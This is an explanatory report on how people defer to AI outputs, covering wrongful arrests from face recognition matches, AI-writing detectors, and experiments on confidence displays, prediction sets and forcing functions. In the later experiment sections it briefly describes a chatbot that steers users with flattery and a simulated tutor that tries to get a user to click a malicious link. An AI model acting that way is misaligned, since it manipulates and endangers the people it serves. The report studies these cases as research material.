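According to the complaint, the police ran the search on photographs that an officer seems to have taken of a computer screen playing the surveillance video. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, circulated the pictures, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied by email. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

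O'Connell seems to have received the percentage without seeing the screen it came from. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant didn't tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored. It isn't clear which system produced the figure. Common Dreams reported in June that it was FACES, a Florida database run by the Pinellas County sheriff that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the original version of the lawsuit, named the sheriff as a defendant. The July version dropped him and refers only to a face recognition database.

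O'Connell called Dillon the same day. Dillon remembers the officer saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the surveillance footage and was "convinced it was you". The table compares what O'Connell allegedly knew with what he told the judge who signed the arrest warrant.

| What O'Connell knew | In the warrant application? |
|---|---|
| The search gave a "93% match" | Yes |
| The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photographs | Yes |
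| She had called the suspect a regular customer, and Dillon lived over 300 miles away | No |
| Licence plate readers in the county hadn't recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around that date | No |
| Dillon denied ever visiting the city and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | No |
| The photographs were of poor quality | No |

The plate readers are weak evidence, since Dillon could have travelled in another car. The manager's remark is much stronger. Suppose O'Connell took 93% to be the chance that Dillon was the man, or odds of about 13 to 1. If the man was 20 times less likely to be a regular customer if he was Dillon, who lives 300 miles away, than if he was someone else, the odds fall to about 0.66 to 1, and the chance to 40%. The factor of 20 is invented and probably too low. So misreading the score doesn't by itself explain the arrest, because even someone who misread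 it should have had serious doubts after weighing the other evidence.

The manager chose Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. Her choice was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the software had picked him for his resemblance to the suspect. The ACLU argues that police choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble the person they already have in mind. An innocent lookalike will then usually be the best match on the page. Suppose the chance that the software's match is right is 9%, and that a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time. If she would pick an ordinary innocent man 10% of the time, her choice raises the chance to 44%. If she would pick a lookalike 60% of the time, her choice raises it only to 12%.

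Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to raise bail. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks after the arrest, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), though the lawsuit describes months of prosecution. The Jacksonville agencies declined to comment. The Pinellas sheriff's office told ABC News that face recognition results are "never 'matches'" and that it was wrong to make an arrest based solely on one.

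### A "100 percent match" in a Reno casino

Jason Killinger's arrest is better evidence of how an officer reasons about a score, because a body camera recorded it. Killinger, a lorry driver for UPS, was gambling at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, on 17 September 2023. The casino's software matched him to a man the court papers call M.E. The casino had barred M.E. for sleeping there. Guards handcuffed Killinger and called the police.

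In *Complaint*, his lawyer, Terri Keyser-Cooper (2025), quotes the recording at length. The guards told the officer, Richard Jager, that the software had found a 100% match. CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino's AI identification software now suing officer* gives the figure as 99.9%, so someone may have rounded it up. Jager acted on what the guards told him and doesn't appear to have seen the software's display.

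Jager did have Killinger's driving licence, which a records check confirmed was valid. M.E.'s licence was also valid, but the two differed in height, weight, eye colour, age, address and signature. Killinger pointed out that his also allowed him to drive double and triple trailers, and Jager checked and agreed that M.E.'s did not.

Jager considered the possibility that Killinger was telling the truth, "which I doubt because their software is pretty cool". He told his supervisor he suspected that a contact at the state licensing office had issued Killinger a second identity. This suspicion follows from taking the 100% figure literally, though it sounds far-fetched. If the match is certain, no document can count against it, and anyone holding a valid licence in another name must have obtained it by fraud.

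The recording also shows that Jager had reasons to trust the match beyond awe of the software. He said such systems were usually reliable and had helped catch murder suspects. He thought the photographs looked alike, and remarked that the computer had reached the same conclusion as his "feeble human brain". At the jail he said he more or less believed Killinger, "but then there's this software". His supervisor had told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle the question. Jager could therefore act on the match without being sure of it, and he left the jail to find out whether it was wrong.

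The fingerprints confirmed that Killinger was who he had repeatedly said he was. By then he had spent about eleven hours in custody. Prosecutors still charged him with trespassing, now under his own name, and he paid a lawyer about $1,800 before the case was dismissed.

Jager testified in January 2026 that he took full responsibility and agreed that the match had needed corroboration and had none, according to the amended lawsuit described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He also testified that the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. In March, Judge Miranda Du gave him qualified immunity for the arrest, a protection for officials who haven't broken clearly established law. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* reports that she also allowed Killinger to sue the city, and that other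 claims against Jager continue, including one that he fabricated evidence. The casino settled for an undisclosed sum.

### An uncorroborated match in Kentucky

The case of Alain Vizcay Osorio produced the clearest legal ruling but provides the least evidence about scores. He was jailed in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque in Florence, Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing.

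On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. To decide whether a case can proceed, a judge asks whether the conduct the plaintiff alleges would be illegal if it happened. The ruling therefore states a legal principle but doesn't establish what Kilmer did.

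*Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter article and so a weaker source than court papers, reports that the software returned two candidates: an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a man with a different name. Unless one man was using both names, at least one candidate had to be wrong. The lawsuit reportedly doesn't explain why Kilmer settled on Osorio, and describes Osorio and the suspect as looking very different. Neither account mentions a percentage or quotes anything Kilmer said at the time, so the case is evidence of reliance on a match but not of the effect of a confidence score.

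### Whether the number made the difference

These cases show that deference happens outside the laboratory, and others show how much harm it can do. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after police in Maryland relied on a false match, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*. Jacksonville's sheriff's office had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina and held him for nearly three months. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Jacksonville case, which cost a man $45,000 and separated him from his daughter for a time.

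The percentage's effect is much harder to establish. Dillon's lawyers blame automation bias and argue that a precise score has an "unwarranted aura of scientific certainty", which is close to the idea of an authority cue. But as Dillon recalls the call, O'Connell spoke about the photographs. Jager repeatedly mentioned the 100%, and his case comes closest to showing that a number had an effect. But he might have made the same arrest if the guards had told him only that the software had recognised M.E.

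A match doesn't seem to need a high score to lead to an arrest. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Lynch for selling $50 worth of crack cocaine after a FACES search. The ACLU reports that the software had assigned low confidence to the match, but that an analyst still passed on Lynch's photograph as that of the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false.

Police also ignore contrary evidence when no software is involved. The Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that sues governments, describes how Florida deputies arrested Jennifer Heath Box in 2022 on a warrant for someone else. Its account mentions no face recognition. A judge let her suit proceed, writing that officers may not ignore "red flags" when they have plenty of time to check.

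The officers' own comparison of the photographs probably influenced them as much as the score did. A face search picks out people who look like the suspect, so an officer who compares the two photographs will tend to agree with the software. The quiz teams in Gor's experiment were also most easily misled when an AI repeated their own mistake. In these arrests, the officer saw the same resemblance that the software had detected, but it conflicted with everything else known about the man.

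These cases also can't be used to estimate how often police defer to false matches. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States, while News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) attributes a figure of more than two dozen since 2019 to Dillon's lawyers. Either number could be a small part of the total, since many people who are wrongly arrested never learn that software was involved. Arrest counts also leave out false matches that officers reject, such as when an officer notices that the man lives 300 miles away. At least 196 agencies had access to FACES in 2022. To calculate a rate of overreliance, researchers would need to know how many false matches those agencies received and how many they rejected.

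### Rules that call a match a lead

Many police forces tell officers not to rely on a face recognition match alone. Under Jacksonville Beach's written order, in force since April 2022, results are "strictly investigative leads" and the department must make its own identification. Florence had a similar policy, according to Osorio's lawsuit. Reno had no policy on face recognition.

If the allegations are true, officers in both Jacksonville Beach and Florence acted against the purpose of their rules. But O'Connell may have complied with the wording of the order, which forbids action based "solely" on the search, because he also had the manager's identification. The order doesn't define independent evidence or include a warning that a line-up built around a match can repeat the software's error. In more than half of the 15 cases the ACLU counts, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from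 a set of photographs. Detroit and Indiana have prohibited arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up.

Police can also get round such a rule by leaving the match out of the warrant application, so that the judge can't question it. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid in 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Fortune (2023) reports that the detective's sworn statement attributed the identification to a "credible source", which Reid's lawyer believes is face recognition software. According to Reid's lawsuit, the deputy chief wrote in an email afterwards that officers had been told "again" that they needed additional evidence. If so, they had heard the rule before, and that hadn't been enough to prevent the arrest.

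This evidence about compliance all comes from cases that went wrong, so it shows that the rules can fail but not that they usually do. Asking an officer to compare the faces more carefully is also a limited safeguard. The ACLU cites simulated tasks in which even professional face examiners made mistakes about 30% of the time. Checking where the man lives, or whether he has a scar, is a better test because the software didn't use that information to choose him.

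### Percentages from detectors of AI-written text

Universities face a related problem with software that estimates how much of a student's essay an AI wrote. Turnitin, which many universities use to check for plagiarism, displays the percentage of the text that its detector classifies as AI-written. A lecturer who sees 93% could easily mistake it for the chance that the student cheated, just as a police officer might misread a similarity score.

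Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that about 750 of them would have been wrongly flagged at the 1% false positive rate the company claimed. If students had used AI for a tenth of those papers and the detector caught 80% of them, it would have flagged 6,000 papers correctly and 675 wrongly. About nine in ten accusations would then have been correct, a higher share than in a face search. The wrongly accused students would still have had to defend themselves against a score without being able to inspect its basis.

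Error rates for AI-text detectors vary widely by detector and by writer. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that seven detectors wrongly classified an average of 61% of essays by people who had learned English as a foreign language as AI-generated. Newer detectors can be much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that the best commercial detector they tested almost never flagged human writing of medium or greater length.

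Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of the referrals after investigating them, and it stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. These totals don't show how many accusations began with a detector's percentage, or how many lecturers saw a high percentage but believed the student.

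## Changes to the display and to the order of work

A lecturer who reads 93% as the chance that a student cheated might not make that mistake if the screen displayed "93% of this essay resembles AI writing" instead. Rewording a display takes a developer very little work. Researchers have proposed many such changes, along with changes to when a user first sees the AI's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, lists two general aims for them, which are to give users accurate expectations of how well a system performs and to counter mental shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion. A fair test of any of these changes has to count right and wrong outputs separately.

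### Words, frequencies and ranges

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. The experiment dates from June 2025, and the paper appeared in October 2026. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about looking after a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose five times too high.

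Most people saw the answer with one of five additions: a label of high or low confidence, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons combined with confident or hesitant wording. The rest saw the answer alone.

People who saw some sign of the AI's confidence rated the answer's accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 3.77 when the sign showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Ratings also averaged 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for wrong ones, so the sign affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Warren and colleagues found no indication that the sign's effect differed between right and wrong answers, so a high-confidence sign probably made the dangerous dose look slightly more accurate too.

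Participants trusted labels more than percentages, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation. This differs from research on human advisers, which found that precise estimates were more persuasive. Perhaps people imagine more than 85% when they read "high confidence". The extra trust doesn't help someone looking at a wrong answer. The differences between formats disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, but a radiographer may never find that out. Participants only rated an answer to somebody else's question, so the experiment doesn't show whether any format would make people keep a correct answer of their own.

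The researchers' earlier interviews with eight AI users suggest that people also misunderstand something more basic, what confidence measures. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that a confident chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Replacing a number with a word doesn't correct this misunderstanding, but a short statement of what the number measures might.

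The case for frequencies comes from psychology. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) that people solve problems about test results much more often when they get counts from a whole population instead of percentages. The counts help because they include how common the condition is. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone who saw scores wording like "correct 9 times out of 10", which only restates a percentage.

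A display closer to Gigerenzer's idea would show the radiographer, for example, that staff had disputed 44 of the last 200 outputs with this score, and that the software had been right in 27 of those disputes. These figures would be directly relevant to her decision whether to challenge the output. The hospital would first have to record disputes and how they ended, and nobody knows yet how staff would respond to such figures.

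A range would show how little evidence a score may be based on. If the software was right in 18 of 20 checked cases, its true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. Seeing that range might stop a user from treating 90% as settled. It shouldn't change many decisions, though, because a user choosing between two answers would still do best to act on roughly the middle of the range. Ranges remain a proposal for the displays considered here.

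### Warnings on uncertain outputs only

In several of the experiments on scores, people became more careful when a score was low and switched to the AI's answer more often when it was high. If developers showed scores only when they were low, people might still take more care without switching more often.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a display that showed the AI's confidence only when the AI was uncertain in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on planning meals with a simulated AI. The experiment detected no difference in performance between people who saw this display and people who never saw the AI's confidence.

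Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlighting the individual words where a language model's output was uncertain. They asked 400 people to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the advice unchanged, while others saw it with highlighting, with a disclaimer, or as hints that left out the answer.

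Of the three changes, highlighting affected people's reliance the least, and it worsened their opinion of the advice. One reason may be that it marks where the model's word choice was uncertain, which isn't necessarily where its claims are most likely to be false. All three changes tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Only the disclaimer made people better at judging when to follow the advice, and only on the LSAT questions.

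Marking only some outputs also makes errors in the rest harder to challenge than before if users learn to read no warning as "checked and fine". In Zhang's experiment, a warning on every output below 70% confidence would mark 16 of the 40 outputs and, by the rough count of errors at each confidence level, about 6.4 of the ten errors. The 24 unmarked outputs would still include about 3.6 errors.

The unmarked errors may include the ones people are best placed to catch. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini answer 952 questions and used its confidence to decide which ones to hand over to people. On 85 questions, the AI was wrong and most of the human raters were right, but the system handed over only nine of these. On the other 76, the AI's confidence averaged 70%, even after the researchers had corrected it for overconfidence.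 On questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, confidence was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Suppose a developer has 19 wrist X-rays that played no part in training and whose diagnoses are known. For each of them, the software calculates 1 minus the share it gave to the correct label, so a bigger number means a worse miss. The developer sorts the 19 numbers and, for a 90% guarantee, takes the 18th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.80. For every new X-ray, the set then includes each label k whose share p meets the condition

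$$1 - p_k \le 0.80$$

The set includes every label with a share of at least 20%. If the software gives 70% to "no fracture", 25% to a fracture of the scaphoid (a small bone at the base of the thumb) and 5% to a fracture of the radius, the radiographer sees "no fracture or scaphoid fracture". If it gives 95% to "no fracture", she sees only "no fracture".

If the new X-ray comes from the same source as the other 19, its miss is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no bigger than the cut-off, in which case the set includes the correct label. The guarantee holds even if the shares are badly overconfident, so the method doesn't need temperature scaling first. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that a stronger guarantee requires larger sets.

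When a user disagrees with the software, a prediction set can keep her answer on the screen. A radiographer who suspects a scaphoid fracture has less reason to doubt her own reading if the software still lists one. But the set's guarantee, like calibration, is an average over all X-rays, so it doesn't apply specifically to the ones she disputes. It can also fail at a hospital with different patients. When the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, the set contains only that answer, and "no fracture" with a 90% guarantee may be as hard to challenge as "no fracture, 95%".

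*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that, across four cancer classification tasks, sets of possible labels included the correct one for 79.7% of the samples that the model had misclassified. In one breast cancer case, the set contained two subtypes and "indeterminate", which would have prompted further testing.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because much of it follows from the guarantee. If a model is right 70% of the time and its sets include the right answer 94% of the time, the sets must include the right answer for 24 of every 30 errors, or 80%. A developer can raise this share by making the sets larger. The sets' usefulness depends on whether a doctor can pick the right answer from them, which the study did not test because no doctors took part.

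The guarantee also depends on who decides what counts as correct. Researchers often evaluate software that writes whole reports on chest X-rays by automatically comparing its text with a doctor's report. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) points out that this penalises a correct finding that the doctor left out. The study instead uses judgements by radiologists who have seen the image.

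*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were more accurate with prediction sets that grew when the model was uncertain than with sets of a fixed size. This supports varying the size of the set, but it doesn't show whether a set makes people resist a wrong output they would have accepted as a single answer.

People also use prediction sets in different ways. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), a set does not show which of its members are more credible, and some people consider only the answers in it. One group of researchers has proposed allowing experts to choose only from the set. With a 90% guarantee, the right answer would then be unavailable in up to one case in ten. This restriction would raise average accuracy in some settings, but it would also make some errors impossible to contest.

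### A model's two best answers

In a study published in May 2026, Xu and colleagues tested a simpler version of these sets. They selected 122 of the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and displayed its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The questions included logic puzzles, reading comprehension and spotting deceptive AI assistants. The raters were non-specialists recruited online, and nothing on the screen indicated that these questions were among those the model was least confident about.

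| Raters' accuracy | AI wrong (76 questions) | AI right (46 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 19.3% | 43.5% |
| With two answers | 24.6% | 60.9% |
| With the question split into parts | 20.5% | 35.8% |

The two answers helped people a great deal when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people took one of its suggestions 61.0% of the time, compared with 77.0% when it was right. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence of overreliance.

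The 61% includes some correct answers, since people who took a suggestion on these questions were right 22% of the time. The researchers classified the AI as wrong from the most common of 20 earlier answers but generated the two displayed suggestions separately, so one of the two was sometimes correct. About 48% of all responses to these questions were therefore wrong answers taken from the screen. People saw the suggestions before answering, and some would have made the same mistake alone, since unaided raters were wrong on four in five of these questions. Overall, seeing two answers made people slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong, though the difference could be due to chance.

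The suggestions did some harm on individual questions. On 15 questions, most unaided raters were right, but most of those who saw two wrong suggestions were wrong. Several of these questions were tedious, and a suggestion may have seemed a good enough reason to stop working. On another 18, most raters were right even though both suggestions were wrong. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct, so showing a second answer isn't enough to ensure that people consider it fairly.

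### Withholding the score, the explanation or the answer

Leaving out a display is the easiest remedy, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. Radiologists in Tang's study seemed to do best with text alone, but those in Pesapane's study followed wrong advice about twice as often without heatmaps as with them.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, published in April 2026, reports an experiment in which an explanation raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. In three stages, 27 students worked out the missing panel of a visual pattern, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a paragraph by a language model. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. Withholding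 the explanation would not have lowered accuracy in this experiment and would have prevented some unjustified confidence.

The same team then gave 80 students ten LSAT questions, with an AI that answered six of them correctly. "Errors corrected" means a student rejected a wrong output and found the right answer.

| What students saw | Right outputs accepted | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
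| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI-written explanation improved both columns, which few remedies do. Without it, more errors would have gone uncorrected. In a parallel experiment with visual puzzles, people corrected the fewest errors (16.2%) when shown the AI-written explanation and the most (37.5%) when shown a probability for every possible answer, but the differences between displays weren't statistically significant.

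The most likely reason for the contrast is that arguments about LSAT questions are easier to check than arguments about visual puzzles. A student can compare a written argument with the text of an LSAT question line by line, and may notice the flaws in a bad one. She has to translate a paragraph about a visual puzzle back into shapes before she can check it. Xu and colleagues similarly concluded from their own results that suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to verify. But the LSAT and the puzzles also involved different AI models, which may explain part of the contrast. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports the same test statistic for errors corrected as for accuracy, which may be a copying mistake.

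The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the system had overruled students automatically whenever its top answer was well ahead of the next. On the visual puzzles, accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The gain in accuracy would have come from overruling students, including some who were right.

Some designs withhold the AI's answer. Bo's hints made people more willing to stand by their own correct answers, but took significantly longer to read. In Xu's study, the system split each question into parts and asked people about those the AI was unsure of. This did not help on questions the AI got wrong and may have hurt on those it got right (bottom row of that study's table). It also failed on every question about deception. In one conversation, a gardening tutor tried to get a user to click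 a malicious link, but the parts the system produced were all about gardening.

There is better evidence for replacing a recommendation with a flag, including from a test on professionals. In 2022, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* had clinicians and lay people read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and decide whether to send medical help or the police. A biased AI recommended the police more often if the man in crisis was Black or Muslim, and both groups followed it. When the AI only flagged a risk of violence and left people to decide what to do about it, their decisions stayed unbiased. For fracture software, the equivalent might be "look again at this area", though the software couldn't flag a fracture it had missed.

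### Evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that most explanations, even in systems that delay the AI's answer, are still used to justify a single machine decision. He proposes a more thorough change, in which the software recommends nothing and instead lays out the evidence for and against each possibility the user names.

A radiographer would enter "fracture" and see the evidence in the image for and against one. Fracture software could already supply some of this by displaying the negative values that Grad-CAM discards, and by showing the map for "fracture" even when the output is "no fracture". Reading the evidence for and against would take her longer on a wrist she might otherwise clear in seconds. One-sided errors could also remain, because if the network never detected the dark line, the display could not show it as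 evidence for either conclusion.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists arguments for alternative answers among proposed remedies. These might help, since the only two displays in Ud Din's review that protected clinicians from wrong outputs were designed to make them reconsider. But Xu's raters saw reasons for two competing answers and still favoured the first, which suggests that the order of the arguments could matter as much as their content.

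### Judging first, waiting or asking

Cognitive forcing functions are interruptions that make people think before they accept a suggestion. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they began in medicine and aviation as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them for AI advice. One group recorded their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

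The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions. On the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and named one with less. The table covers only these wrong suggestions.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
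|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Chose the AI's whole replacement | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient and cut agreement with the AI's choice by 16 points. On the complete decision, the drop in agreement could have been due to chance. People without any AI still did much better on these questions than the forcing groups, so forcing reversed less than half of the AI's harm to performance. The three forcing methods didn't differ detectably. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so forcing may help least the users who most need it.

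Several later papers describe forcing as unpopular with users. People in this experiment rated the forced versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but they didn't find the task harder or want to use the system significantly less.

A more serious drawback is that forcing also lowers reliance on correct suggestions, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes. The published averages allow a rough estimate of this effect. People who saw suggestions at once found the right ingredient 56% of the time overall, compared with 57% for those with forcing. The first group scored only 8% on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, so they must have scored about 72% where it was right. The same calculation gives 67% for the forced groups. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when suggestions were wrong and lowered it by about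 five when they were right. Because right suggestions were three times as common, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Later tests have been less favourable. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other tricks to steer their choices. With no protection, they went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%, but the same warning had no detectable effect when people also had to write a reply to it. Perhaps writing the reply distracted them from the chatbot's message. The groups, of 30 people each, may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to counter a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies.

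Recording a first judgement, unlike adding a delay or a button, keeps people in practice and leaves a record of their doubts. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of experiments from 2023, found that people who had sorted simulated medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after it was gone. If a radiographer enters "fracture" and then changes it to "no fracture" after seeing the software's 95% score, her first reading stays in the record, where a colleague can find it. However, entering a reading for every wrist takes time, and staff under pressure may start entering whatever is quickest.

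### Tests with professionals

Most of this evidence comes from members of the public, who had no training to fall back on and little to lose.

| Change | Who took part in the best test | Own answer recorded first? |
|---|---|---|
| Words in place of a percentage | Public | No |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Public | Yes |
| Conformal sets | Public | No |
| Two best answers | Public | No |
| No heatmap | Six radiologists | Yes, at least a month earlier |
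| Flag in place of a recommendation | Clinicians and public | No |
| Evidence for and against | Nobody yet, in Miller's form | – |
| Own judgement first | Public | Yes |
| Delay, or answer on request | Public | No |

Removing heatmaps is the only change that has been tested in a comparison where professionals had already given their own reading, and Pesapane's result favours keeping the heatmaps. The intensive-care physicians in Nagendran's experiment and the residents in the paediatric emergency study all judged first, so neither study shows what difference that made. Time pressure could also change the results in a real clinic, although *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on whether it increases automation bias as ambiguous.

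### When the AI is usually right

Any measure that makes people reject right outputs becomes more expensive as systems improve, because there are more right outputs to reject. If an AI is right with probability a, and a measure gains g points of accuracy on wrong outputs and loses l points on right ones, the overall change is

$$(1 - a)\,g - a\,l$$

With the estimates from the meal experiment, g is 19 and l is 5. The last column of the table gives the break-even point for forcing when accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one.

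| AI accuracy | Change in user's accuracy (points) | Break-even: harm of accepting a wrong output, relative to rejecting a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | +1.0 | 0.8 times |
| 90% | −2.6 | 2.4 times |
| 95% | −3.8 | 5 times |
| 99% | −4.8 | 26 times |

Forcing no longer improves overall accuracy once the AI is right about 79% of the time, and much current software is more accurate than that. The estimates are rough, and the gains and losses might change with a better AI. Still, the objection is sound for tasks in which all mistakes are equally serious.

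Mistakes in a hospital rarely do equal harm. A patient sent home with a broken wrist may suffer far more than a patient with a healthy wrist who waits for a second opinion. If a clinician rejects a correct AI output and the disagreement goes to a colleague, the rejection needn't lead to a wrong diagnosis and takes only the colleague's time.

A hospital could also have every user record a first reading but require only those who disagree with the software to stop and look again. In the earlier example of 200 outputs marked 90%, the software is wrong in 17 of the 44 that the radiographer disputes. If forcing had the same effects there as in the meal experiment, it would raise accuracy in those 44 cases by about four points, but applying it to all 200 outputs would lower accuracy.

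This stops working once the software is far better than its user. If the software is right 99% of the time, the same radiographer will dispute about 31 outputs in 200, and fewer than two of those outputs will be wrong. The hospital then has to decide whether catching those errors is worth rechecking about 30 correct outputs.

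## Procedures and legal rights for contesting an output

A radiographer who still suspects a fracture after seeing "no fracture, 95%" needs someone with the power to change the diagnosis to consider her objection. A woman refused a loan by a bank's software is in a similar position. She could accept the refusal and ask what to change before applying again, such as paying off a credit card. Researchers call this recourse, and it assumes that the decision was right. Contestation seeks to reverse a decision that may be wrong. An explanation may help with either, but it doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider.

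### A refused loan

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define contestability by comparing three decisions, each of which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

$$d^* = y, \qquad d = 1 \text{ if } p(x) > \tau, \qquad \hat{d} = 1 \text{ if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

The first decision is the one the bank would make if it could see the future, since y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. The second uses her true characteristics x, the true chance p that someone with those characteristics repays, and the bank's chosen cut-off τ. The third is the bank's actual decision, which relies on a model's estimate of that chance and on the bank's data about her, either of which could be wrong.

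If the actual decision differs from the first, it is "normatively contestable". If it differs from the second, it is "epistemically contestable", which means the bank has misapplied its own standard.

Suppose the bank approves anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Its file on the applicant includes an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with the same name, so the model puts her chance at 70% and the bank refuses her the loan. Without that debt, her true chance is 88%. The refusal is epistemically contestable, even if she would later have lost her job and failed to repay.

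If the file had been correct and her true chance of repaying had been 70%, the bank would have followed its own standard. Yet seven in ten applicants like her would have repaid, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. She could still argue that the cut-off is unfair, but Freiesleben and colleagues do not address such ethical objections.

They also show why an explanation is seldom enough to reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a model refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. A difference that small shouldn't matter, so the model must be wrong about one of the two requests, but the mistake could be the approval. The explanation reveals an error close to the applicant's case without showing that the refusal was wrong. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights the wrong area can reveal a flaw in the model without showing that its output was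 wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better grounds for a challenge. One is incorrect data, such as the other woman's debt. To use this ground, the applicant has to see her file and find out what the model would decide without that entry. Another is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a new employment contract. A student accused of cheating could produce earlier drafts of the essay, and a radiographer could point to pain in the patient's thumb, which software can't detect from the image alone.

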